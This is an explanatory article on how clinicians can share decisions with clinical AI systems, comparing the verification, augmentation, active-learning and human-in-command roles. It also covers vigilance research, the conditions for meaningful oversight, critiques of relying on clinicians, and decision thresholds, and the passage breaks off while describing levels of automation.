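# Human roles in AI-assisted clinical decisions: verification, augmentation, active learning and human-in-command

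## Four roles a clinician can have beside an AI system

A hospital or clinic can divide a decision between a clinician and an AI system in several ways. Most such systems are machine-learning models, which apply statistical patterns from past patients' records or images to a new patient. A model may mark a suspicious area on a mammogram, estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), or suggest a drug dose. In most of these uses, a clinician still has a role before the patient's care changes, ranging from a quick confirmation to making the whole decision. Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe four roles (verification, augmentation, active learning and human-in-command) and match each to a level of clinical risk.

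### One chest scan, four roles

For example, a 62-year-old man has been coughing for two months. A CT scan of his chest shows an eight-millimetre spot, called a nodule, in his right lung. It could be an early cancer or a scar from an old infection. The hospital's software finds nodules and estimates how likely each one is to be malignant.

Under verification, the software reads the scan first and drafts a finding, such as a suspicious nodule in the right upper lobe. A radiologist then examines the spot and confirms or rejects the finding before a report goes to the patient's doctor. Rejecting an AI output is called an override.

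Under augmentation, the radiologist writes the finding herself instead of signing a draft. The software gives her a probability of cancer, say 30%, and perhaps a measurement of how much the nodule has grown since an earlier scan. She weighs these against the man's smoking history and the shape of the nodule, then recommends a biopsy or a second scan in three months.

In active learning, the developer also uses her reading to improve the software. Suppose she decides that the spot is a scar and rejects the software's mark. The hospital stores her correction with thousands of others, the developer retrains the model on them, and a later version marks fewer scars. The retraining has no effect on this man's report, because it only changes how the software reads later patients' scans.

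For human-in-command, suppose instead that the nodule turns out to be cancer, and a surgeon and her patient have to decide whether to remove part of the lung. Software estimates the risk of complications. The surgeon bases her plan on her own examination, her colleagues' opinions and what the patient wants, and she may choose whether to use the estimate.

All four versions keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must act before an AI output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the AI acts without prior review, and a person monitors it and can step in afterwards. If the software booked the follow-up scan by itself and the radiologist looked through the week's bookings on Friday, she would be on the loop. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, call the distinction between in and on the loop the most common one in a field without standard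 terms. They add that applications with high potential for harm usually need a person in the loop, or "over" it (in charge of the system's goals and limits), while monitoring may be enough where little is at stake.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, human or software, separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags as positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader classifies as clear. If 10 of 1,000 screening scans show cancer, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags nine of the ten cancers and 99 of the 990 scans without cancer. A radiologist who checks the flagged scans therefore reads 108 to find nine cancers. She can find the tenth only if she reads the unflagged scans too.

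In the mammography work that Olawade and colleagues describe, radiologists examine the whole image as well as the flagged areas, so they may catch what the software missed. Their table of roles gives a shorter version, in which the software flags a lesion and the radiologist confirms it. This check removes false alarms but cannot catch missed disease, which is the danger for which they recommend verification.

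Even a full reading is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence. The radiologist may confirm a mark she would not have made herself, or pass an unmarked scan too quickly. In *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries*, Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues (2023) list automation bias among several routes to overreliance on AI. Another is the ordering effect, in which a recommendation carries more weight because of when it arrives.

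### The roles and their risk levels

Olawade and colleagues briefly define each role and say where it belongs. They argue that verification suits cancer screening or stroke detection because a missed case (a false negative) has severe consequences, and that augmentation suits triage, dosing and discharge planning, where AI output should inform an action without determining it. They recommend active learning where continuous improvement is the priority, and human-in-command where liability, ethical complexity and the patient's values call for a physician's authority.

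| Role | What the AI does | What the human does | Clinical example | Risk level in the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Produces an output first | Confirms or rejects it before anyone acts | Software flags a lesion on a mammogram; a radiologist confirms it | High-risk diagnosis |
| Augmentation | Supplies analysis or advice | Forms the decision | Software suggests a drug dose; a clinician adjusts it | Moderate |
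| Active learning | Changes over time with human feedback | Responds to outputs, and the responses refine the system | Clinicians' responses refine the alerts from patients' home monitors | Low to moderate, and research |
| Human-in-command | Offers suggestions only | Acts as the primary decision-maker | Software predicts sepsis; an intensive-care physician decides on treatment | Very high: intensive care, surgery, end-of-life care |

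Oddly, the clinician's role in the table does not grow steadily with risk. She forms the decision at moderate risk, checks one drafted by the software at high risk, which is arguably a smaller role, and forms it again at very high risk. The likely explanation is that the verification row covers diagnosis, mostly from images, while the augmentation and human-in-command rows mainly cover how to manage a patient's care. The roles therefore depend partly on the kind of task, although the scheme attributes them to risk.

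Olawade and colleagues say that the choice of role should depend on task complexity, regulation and users' preferences as well as risk. These criteria can conflict. In their view, highly complex tasks benefit from augmentation and very risky ones need human-in-command, but many decisions in intensive care are both complex and risky. They also suggest that clinicians who are sceptical of AI might begin with human-in-command and move to augmentation as trust grows, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-in-command is essential because of the decision's risk.

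The evidence behind the scheme is a narrative review. The team searched four databases for work published between January 2018 and June 2025 and grouped the findings by theme. They acknowledge that they did not pool results, extract data in a standard form or assess the studies' risk of bias. They report comparisons of human-AI work with AI alone or clinicians alone, but none between roles on the same task. The risk column is therefore expert judgement, which may be good but has not been derived from outcomes.

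A bolder claim, in a note under one of the review's tables, is that combined human-AI arrangements "consistently demonstrate superior performance" over both full automation and unaided clinicians. That is a strong claim to base on studies of uneven quality, and in their limitations section the team ask for cautious interpretation and warn that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Their search also excluded studies that looked only at fully automated AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes more mixed results in the earlier literature, including cases where AI help made human decisions worse and settings where the AI alone did better than the human and AI together.

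(A warning about words: that paper uses "augmentation" for a result, the case in which AI help improves a person's decisions, and "impairment" for the opposite. For Olawade and colleagues augmentation is an arrangement, and it remains augmentation when the advice does harm. The word has the second meaning from here on.)

### Human-in-command in European policy

The phrase "human-in-command" was used in EU policy discussions before it described a clinical role. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body through which employers, workers and civil-society groups comment on EU policy. On 31 May 2017 it adopted *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an own-initiative opinion on the effects of AI on the market, employment and society. In the EESC's announcement, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, called for a human-in-command approach, by which she meant more than technical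 control. She said people should be in command of "if, when and how AI is used", and gave medical decisions as one example, where society should decide whether it wants AI to make them at all. The EESC (2019) repeated the call in a position paper that January.

Three months later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the term human-in-command in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines describe it as the broadest of three forms of oversight, alongside human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decides whether and when to use it in a given situation.

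Olawade and colleagues' version is much narrower, covering one decision about one patient when the AI is already running. For example, an intensive-care physician might receive sepsis predictions on every screen and be free to disregard any of them, but have no say over whether the hospital keeps the software. She is in command in the clinical sense but not in the European sense, in which command belongs to whoever bought the system and can switch it off.

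Human command can also exist without a human in the loop. A hospital board might study a chest X-ray system for a year, decide to let it report clearly normal films with no radiologist involved, audit the results each month and keep the power to withdraw it. The board would then have command in something close to Muller's sense. A human-in-command requirement in a policy document therefore does not necessarily mean that a physician must make each decision, and having a physician make each decision is not enough to meet it.

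### Where the roles overlap

Verification, augmentation and human-in-command describe who decides, while active learning describes how the software changes. In the chest scan example, the radiologist's correction can help train a later model whether she was checking a draft or writing her own finding with a score beside her. A hospital can use any of the other three roles with or without retraining the software. Olawade and colleagues come close to making the same distinction. When they imagine future systems that change the clinician's role from case to case, depending on her experience, the difficulty of the case or the software's confidence, they name only verification, augmentation and human-in-command.

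The "low to moderate" label for active learning makes most sense as a limit on where a hospital should let software change while in use. Olawade and colleagues' requirements for this role include monitoring of the model's performance and governance to stop it drifting towards unintended behaviour. These are sensible precautions for a changing product, but they don't specify what the clinician should do while it changes.

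The term "active learning" is also ambiguous. In machine learning, it refers to a narrower method in which the model selects the cases that a human should label next. Lazaros and colleagues trace this method to algorithms of the 1990s and present it as a way to make good use of scarce expert attention. They use "interactive machine learning" for models that developers update repeatedly from people's ongoing input, which is closer to what Olawade and colleagues mean by active learning. A home-monitoring service that adjusts its alerts according to which ones nurses dismiss counts as active learning in the four-role scheme, but not in the technical sense, because the service did not select those alerts for what it could learn from them.

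The label "human in the loop" also only partly fits patient monitoring. Olawade and colleagues describe software that filters hospital alarms before staff see them, and they report reductions in the alarm burden of up to 80%. A nurse or physician reviews and acts on the alarms that get through. When the software suppresses an alarm, its output takes effect at once without human review, so any missed emergencies would be among the suppressed alarms.

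Augmentation and human-in-command are even harder to tell apart. In Olawade and colleagues' example of augmentation, an emergency physician uses AI risk scores when making triage decisions. In their example of human-in-command, an intensive-care physician uses AI sepsis predictions when deciding on treatment. In both, the software supplies an estimate and a doctor decides. The differences are the stakes and the formal requirements. For human-in-command, Olawade and colleagues ask that the software present its output as a suggestion rather than a directive, that the hospital document the physician's authority, and that liability rules place responsibility on clinicians.

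Augmentation and human-in-command could be distinguished by how much weight the physician gives the AI's analysis, since an augmented decision relies on it and a physician in command treats it as a minor aid. A hospital can't set this weight by choosing a label, though. How much a tired physician relies on a sepsis score depends on her and the score, and if she follows every alert, she isn't really in command even if the hospital says she is. To control the weight, the hospital would have to change something she can't help noticing, such as whether the score appears before or after she records her own view.

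Verification and augmentation can be hard to tell apart. Olawade and colleagues classify emergency triage as augmentation, but they describe the AI as suggesting a priority for each patient, which physicians then "validate and adjust". This fits their definition of verification equally well, because a physician validates a proposed answer before anyone acts on it. The practical difference seems to be whether the software gives a complete answer to the clinical question (this patient goes first) or only information that bears on it (this patient's risk score is high). Their scheme doesn't make this distinction.

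### Two other ways to sort the arrangements

Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, started from what happens on the screen. They reviewed 105 experiments and other user studies from healthcare, finance, law and elsewhere, published between 2013 and June 2023, and wrote out each interaction as a sequence of steps. Some studies tested several arrangements, which gave 131 sequences. Seven patterns recurred, and a sequence could contain more than one:

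- AI-first assistance, in which the person sees the case and the AI's answer together (67 sequences);
- AI-follow assistance, in which the person makes a preliminary judgement and then sees the AI's answer (28);
- request-driven assistance, in which the person has to ask for the AI's answer or for supporting information (25);
- secondary assistance, in which the AI supplies something relevant that is not itself an answer (16);
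- user-guided adjustment, in which the person corrects or alters what the AI works from (9);
- delegation, in which the person or the AI hands the decision to the other (9);
- AI-guided dialogue, in which the system prompts the person for information step by step (6).

This list separates things that the four roles combine. Secondary assistance distinguishes a piece of information from an answer. Feedback that improves the model is classed as a type of user-guided adjustment, separate from the patterns that describe who decides. Delegation covers arrangements in which the AI's decision takes effect without a human check, for which Olawade and colleagues have no role.

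Above all, the list shows that a clinician's role does not always determine when she sees the AI output. In the verification role the output comes first by definition, but augmentation and human-in-command allow either order: the radiologist might see the 30% estimate before she has looked at the nodule or after she has made up her mind. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, a report of two experiments with written scenarios, likewise treats the kind of support and its timing as separate matters. Software may describe (highlight a region, measure a change) or diagnose, and in either case the physician may see its output alongside the scan or only after assessing the scan. This report uses the terms AI-first order and clinician-first order for the two sequences.

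In healthcare, AI-first assistance appeared 14 times, secondary assistance seven times, AI-follow and request-driven assistance four times each, and delegation once. These counts cover arrangements that researchers built for studies and don't measure how common each one is in hospitals. Across all fields, 39 of the 105 studies used a simulated AI, and most of the decision tasks went to people without expertise in them.

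Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, take the separation further by describing each trial on four dimensions: the AI's task, its relationship to the human (such as tool, decision-support resource or collaborator), the configuration of the interaction, and which people take part. The configurations include AI-first and AI-follows arrangements with a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and AI that acts without oversight. The four dimensions contain 29 categories in total, and one trial can fall into several.

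They then tested how consistently raters applied the scheme. Two human experts and six large language models read the registry entries of 15 trials and marked each category as true, false or uncertain. An average of 7.6 of the eight raters agreed on whether the AI was a tool, but only 4.9 agreed on whether the AI's output followed a human judgement, and 4.1 on whether a human was on the loop. With eight raters and two main answers, 4.1 is about the lowest possible agreement. The raters' combined verdict was that 13 of the 15 trials had a human in the loop, with the AI giving its output first, and that nine had a human on the loop, so at least seven trials received both labels.

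The registry entries were a large part of the problem. One trial used a device that assesses how patients walk after a joint replacement and gives them a report with six personalised exercises. Nurses checked that the patients could do the exercises and removed unsuitable ones. From the entry, Woolley and colleagues could not tell whether anyone reviewed the AI's report, or whether the nurses or the AI had chosen the exercises. Those details determine whether the nurses' role was verification, augmentation or possibly neither. The sample was small, and the team had deliberately included entries that they expected to be hard to classify, so agreement on a random sample could well be higher. They also left out attached documents and published papers, which might have settled some of the doubts.

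Matching the clinician's role to the risk of the task has some descriptive support. Woolley and colleagues summarise a 2026 scoping review by You and Li, which examined 85 publications on how doctors and AI divide their work and found that the pattern of collaboration varied with the task's risk and the degree of automation. Designers already do roughly what Olawade and colleagues recommend, but that does not establish whether patients fare better. A trial can help to answer that question only if its report states who saw the case first, what the AI output contained and who could stop the output from taking effect.

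## What each role asks of the clinician

Each role assumes that the clinician has certain abilities, such as spotting a wrong answer or managing without the software. Engineers met similar problems in factories and aircraft long before hospitals used AI, and researchers in human factors (the study of people working with machines) have a theory of them. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about control rooms and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that an engineer who automates a plant because its operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the engineer cannot automate. The operators have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Both jobs need skills and current knowledge that people maintain by running the plant themselves, which they do less once it is automated.

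A radiologist who checks the software's findings is like a plant operator who watches the system, and a physician who must treat a patient when the software fails is like an operator who takes over. The comparison is loose because a plant runs continuously, while clinicians mostly decide case by case.

### Verification: noticing rare errors

Under verification, a clinician has to notice a few wrong outputs among many right ones. Bainbridge thought that nobody could keep up this kind of watching for long. She relied on experiments by Mackworth, in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after 30 minutes, a decline known as the vigilance decrement (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*). Bainbridge added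 that making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A radiologist who has to tick a box for every AI finding could easily do so without checking the finding.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues looked for this decline in real clinical work, using mammograms from 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Two experts, from a pool of 360, had read each woman's images separately. The experts' cancer detection rate did not fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 3.2% by the 200th woman. An earlier Norwegian study had found that detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases.

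These readers chose their own pace and breaks and had to decide about every image, while Mackworth's observers waited for a signal. Checking drafted findings probably falls between these two tasks.

Rarity may be a bigger problem than time on task. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

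Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because the second reading was obviously an experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Still, all six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

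In the earlier example of 1,000 screening scans, one in 12 of the flagged scans shows cancer, compared with one in 892 of the rest. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, a radiologist who reads every scan is least likely to find the one cancer that the software missed. More sensitive software would make such cancers even rarer. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model seldom makes errors.

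There is no known easy remedy for missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and false alarms rose as well.

Verification also requires a judgement independent of the software's output. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist, reading alone, misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 2%. If she misses everything the software misses, 10% of cancers are still missed and her check adds nothing to sensitivity. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, treat this independence as a condition of meaningful oversight and call for research on "human–AI error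 convergence", the tendency of the two to err on the same cases.

Bainbridge's more basic objection was that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound standard for rejecting a decision and can only ask whether it looks acceptable. This applies less to a radiologist, who can read the scan herself and may know things about the patient that the software doesn't, than to a physician given a risk score calculated from hundreds of measurements, which no physician could recalculate at the bedside.

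### Augmentation: weighing the advice

With augmentation, the clinician has to combine the software's advice with her own evidence, so she needs to know how far to trust the software for patients like hers. If she puts the chance that a nodule is cancer at 10%, based on the patient's history, and the software marks it as suspicious, her new estimate depends on the software's accuracy. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a mark is nine times as likely if the nodule is cancer as if it isn't. This raises the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 1:1, a 50% chance. If the specificity at her hospital is actually 70%, a mark is only three times as likely with cancer, and the chance is 25%. The same mark might therefore justify a biopsy at one hospital but a repeat scan in three months at the other.

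The calculation also assumes that her 10% came from evidence the software had not used. If she had already considered the nodule's ragged edge and the software marked the nodule because of that edge, she would count the same evidence twice. She therefore needs some idea of what an output is based on, as well as how accurate it is.

AHRQ lists two habits that make this harder. Clinicians may examine an output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspect, and a plausible AI diagnosis may stop them from considering less common ones. Explanations from the software may not correct either habit. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff, recommends showing what contributed to a risk score but warns that very detailed or poorly calibrated explanations can create unwarranted trust.

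### Active learning: giving labels worth learning from

When a clinician's responses retrain the software, her mistakes can affect later patients. As *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains, many of the cases she labels in the technical form of active learning may be ones the model is uncertain about. Experts may well disagree about these cases, so she needs consistent criteria and time to apply them.

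When software learns from a clinician's everyday responses, she may not realise she is labelling data. A nurse might dismiss an alert from a patient's home monitor because it is false, because she has already phoned the patient, or because she is busy with someone else. If the system records all three as false alarms, a later version may suppress similar alerts that are correct. Automation bias causes a similar problem. If a radiologist accepts a wrong mark from the software, it becomes a training example, and the model is retrained as if the mark were correct. Active learning therefore requires clinicians to judge independently, as verification does, and also needs a way to record why they responded as they did.

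### Human-in-command: managing without the software

A physician in command must be able to make the whole decision alone, since otherwise she can't safely refuse the software's suggestion. Bainbridge explained why this ability is hard to keep. Physical skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less well if they seldom need it. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run a plant by hand.

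Operators also need a current picture of the process, which human-factors researchers call situational awareness. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A physician could be in the same position if she relied on software to follow twelve patients overnight and then had to decide quickly about one of them.

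Ong and colleagues use the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as their example. The pilots were relying on an automatic throttle to control their speed and didn't realise they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air, and the crash killed four passengers by the paper's count. Pilots have a rule that when they no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they do.

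From this history Ong and colleagues draw several proposals for medicine:

- clinicians should treat a minimum number of cases without AI, and hospitals should measure how they perform on them;
- trainees should perhaps not use AI in clinical care until they have basic competence, because someone who never learned a skill has a worse problem than someone who lost it;
- simulations should include cases in which the AI fails;
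- hospitals should hold unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI where its use has become routine.

Some of this already exists on a small scale. For example, the UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests its human graders. But Ong and colleagues acknowledge that medicine lacks aviation's central, well-funded safety structures and that patients vary more than aircraft do. They offer their proposals as transferable principles and don't test them. Finding out whether clinicians lose skill after working with AI would require hospital records.

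Command also requires the standing to refuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Those operators clearly had the practical power and the confidence to refuse, and a physician may have less of both. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, point out that once an AI tool becomes part of normal practice, clinicians may be expected to use it, so leaving it out has consequences.

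### Four conditions for real oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary that involving a clinician does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, her judgement protects patients only if she has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. They want hospitals to build these conditions into every stage from buying a system to retiring it, instead of relying on individual vigilance. The conditions are general. Applied to the four roles, they might look like this:

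| Condition | Verification | Augmentation | Active learning | Human-in-command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | She knows which errors the software tends to make, including what it misses | She knows how accurate it is for patients like hers and what evidence it uses | She knows which of her actions count as labels | She can make the decision without it and knows when to leave it out |
| Time | She can read the whole case | She can form her own estimate and compare it with the advice | She can consider each label and give a reason | She can keep her own picture of the patient and practise unaided |
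| Authority | She can reject an output without permission | She can depart from the advice | She can answer "uncertain" and have a bad label removed | She can refuse to use the software for this patient |
| Ability to intervene | The output has no effect until she acts | She can change the plan before anyone carries it out | Someone can restore an earlier version of the model | She can switch to a working alternative |

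Failing one condition can make the others useless. A nurse may have the knowledge, time and authority to overrule alarm-filtering software, for example, but she can't act on an alarm that never reaches her.

The clinician can supply very little of what these roles require by herself. She can study how a system works only if its developer or the hospital tells her how it performs. The hospital decides how many cases she gets and whether an output waits for her approval.

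### A time budget

Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. A clinician has enough time if the number of AI outputs in a shift, multiplied by the minutes a proper check takes, is no more than the minutes available.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that experts took a mean of 69 seconds to read each woman's mammograms. We assume that a proper check of an AI finding means a full reading at that speed, and that a radiologist has four hours for these checks. We use purely illustrative figures for a hospital physician, who receives 40 sepsis alerts in a shift, needs five minutes per alert to check the chart and see the patient, and can spare an hour in total.

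| Task | Outputs per shift | Minutes per proper check | Minutes needed | Minutes available | Share checked properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 200 | 1.15 | 230 | 240 | All |
| Mammograms, doubled workload | 400 | 1.15 | 460 | 240 | 52% |
| Sepsis alerts | 40 | 5 | 200 | 60 | 30% |

In the doubled workload, the radiologist has 36 seconds per woman. This happens to be the median reading time in the English data, so a manager might think it was enough. But half the readings took longer than the median, some of them much longer, which is why the mean was nearly twice as high. (Some of the longest probably include interruptions, so 69 seconds may be a little generous.)

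The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects, falls accordingly. If a proper check catches 80% of wrong outputs and a glance catches 20%, the radiologist catches 80% with 200 women. With 400, she can properly check only 52% of cases and must glance at the rest, so she catches about 51% overall. She would do better if she could tell which outputs needed a longer look, but identifying them is part of the task.

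A fully independent check takes about as long as reading the scan without AI. The radiologist may still save time on writing the report, but verification shortens the reading mainly when the radiologist checks less independently. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

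### The case against relying on the clinician

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (*Clinician in the loop*, *BMJ*, 2026) argue that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the software was right, the patient is harmed by a delayed diagnosis and the endocrinologist may be liable.

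Accepting a false alarm from the AI harms the patient but rarely gets the doctor into trouble, while overriding a true one could harm both. A careful endocrinologist might therefore order the biopsy even when she is 95% sure the alarm is false and has the formal authority to override it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They argue that this relies on the fragile assumption that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of opaque systems. Many of those systems, including locally built risk scores and general-purpose chatbots, have had no regulatory review, so the clinician may be the main safeguard.

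W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that national bodies can do some of the work of governing AI and hospitals can do more, but much of it is left to the individual clinician. He thinks the current system relies too much on clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

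Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, arguing that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection (summarized and excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*). Lack of time, automation bias and institutional pressure turn reviews into quick approvals. They consider it unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, to assume that a reviewer is always available in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients.

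They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't detect harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A simple calculation supports the second claim. In the English screening data, screening found cancer in about eight women in 1,000. A radiologist who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year would meet about 41 such cancers, including about two in a group that makes up 5% of patients. If the software misses 10% of cancers generally but 20% in that group, it would miss about 0.4 of the group's cancers a year among her patients instead of 0.2, a difference nobody could notice. Across 100 such radiologists, it would miss 40 instead of 20, and an audit might well find the difference.

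Abulibdeh and colleagues want communities to share control of AI governance, with the power to suspend harmful systems. They also want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. At the bedside, they would treat AI output as one consideration in a shared deliberation.

### What would settle the dispute

The reply to these critics is that they describe oversight without the conditions it needs. A radiologist who has enough time, is told where the software fails and can easily override it may catch most of its errors. The English screening data offer some support, because experts who controlled their own pace kept up their detection of rare cancers for hours. Van de Sande and colleagues agree with the critics that individual vigilance is not enough. The disagreement is about how much a well-supported clinician could achieve, and whether hospitals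 would ever pay for the support.

Researchers could test the part about clinicians by inserting known AI errors into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with known cancers, and randomly assigning some sessions to have full reading time, information on the software's weaknesses and overrides that need no written defence. If clinicians in those sessions caught nearly as many errors as they would catch reading alone, without rejecting many more correct outputs, the reply would hold for that task. If they caught hardly more than colleagues under normal conditions, the critics would be right that the weakness lies in the role itself. Removing only the written defence would test Toro-Tobon and colleagues' point about the burden of an override. The inserted cases would mainly serve to measure how many errors clinicians catch, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding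 such cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading.

The researchers would also have to record how long the checks took, because a hospital that bought the software to save time might not keep up checks that took as long as unaided reading. Detecting harm to small groups requires pooled audits, whatever the individual reviewer can do. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, calls the protective value of such safeguards an empirical question that depends on whether safety and patients' autonomy improve in practice. Even a very high catch rate would not settle who should answer for the errors that remain.

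## How stakes and reversibility bear on the choice of role

A quick check that catches few errors can still be worth making if each error would be disastrous, while a thorough check can waste a clinician's time if a phone call the next day would put things right. The criteria that Olawade and colleagues give for choosing among the four roles include risk but not reversibility, the share of a loss that someone can still undo after noticing the error.

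The risk levels may indirectly capture some of the difference in reversibility. The very-high-risk level includes surgery and end-of-life care, where mistakes are often permanent. But it also includes stepping intensive care up or down. A doctor who puts a patient on a ventilator too early can usually take the patient off it a day later, whereas a death after support is withdrawn can't be reversed.

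Other frameworks have a similar gap. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* ranks uses by how severe and direct the harm from an error could be, with time-critical actions in the top tier. Yu does include reversibility, along with potential harm and urgency, among the factors that should determine how much protection a patient gets, but doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. Decision theory offers a way to do that.

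### The treatment threshold

Doctors often have to decide on treatment without knowing whether the patient has the disease. In the 1970s the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how sure a doctor needs to be before treating. Let B be the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated and C the harm of treating a healthy one. If the probability of disease is P, withholding treatment has an expected harm of P × B, and treating has an expected harm of (1 − P) × C. These are equal when P = C/(B + C), the treatment threshold. If a missed infection is nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 10%.

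The harms include side effects, expense, antibiotic resistance and anything else that matters, and doctors can rarely put numbers on all of them. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, therefore reverse the formula, starting with the probability and asking how many times worse under-treatment would have to be than over-treatment to justify treatment. In their example, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Under-treatment would have to be about 16 times worse. They think it probably isn't, so they would wait, as current recommendations advise.

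Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a third choice, ordering a test before deciding. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one she should treat without testing. A test is worth its cost and risk only between the two, where the result is likely enough to change her decision.

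A clinician's review of an AI output is like such a test, but for errors in the output instead of disease in the patient. The catch rate corresponds to the test's sensitivity, and overturning a correct output is a false positive. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, writes the expected cost of testing as the sum of the costs of missed disease, false positives and the test itself. The review model below has the same three parts.

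### The value of keeping options open

The treatment threshold is based on the relative harms of two mistakes and leaves out whether the doctor could wait and learn more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this problem for land development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They argued that a society should be slower to develop land whose future value is uncertain, because wilderness can't be restored after it is built on, whereas a decision to wait can be reversed the next year.

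The OECD, in a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn during the delay. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to a separate 1974 paper by Claude Henry.

Radiologists already apply this reasoning when they recommend a second scan in three months for a small lung nodule. A surgeon can remove part of the lung after the second scan but can't put it back if the nodule turns out to be a scar. The radiologist would have no reason to wait if they would learn nothing from the second scan, and less reason if the nodule looked likely to spread within three months, because waiting would then also close off options.

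### Matching automation to the cost of error

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different level on a ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, which is close to verification. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer proceeds. At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person, who is on the loop.

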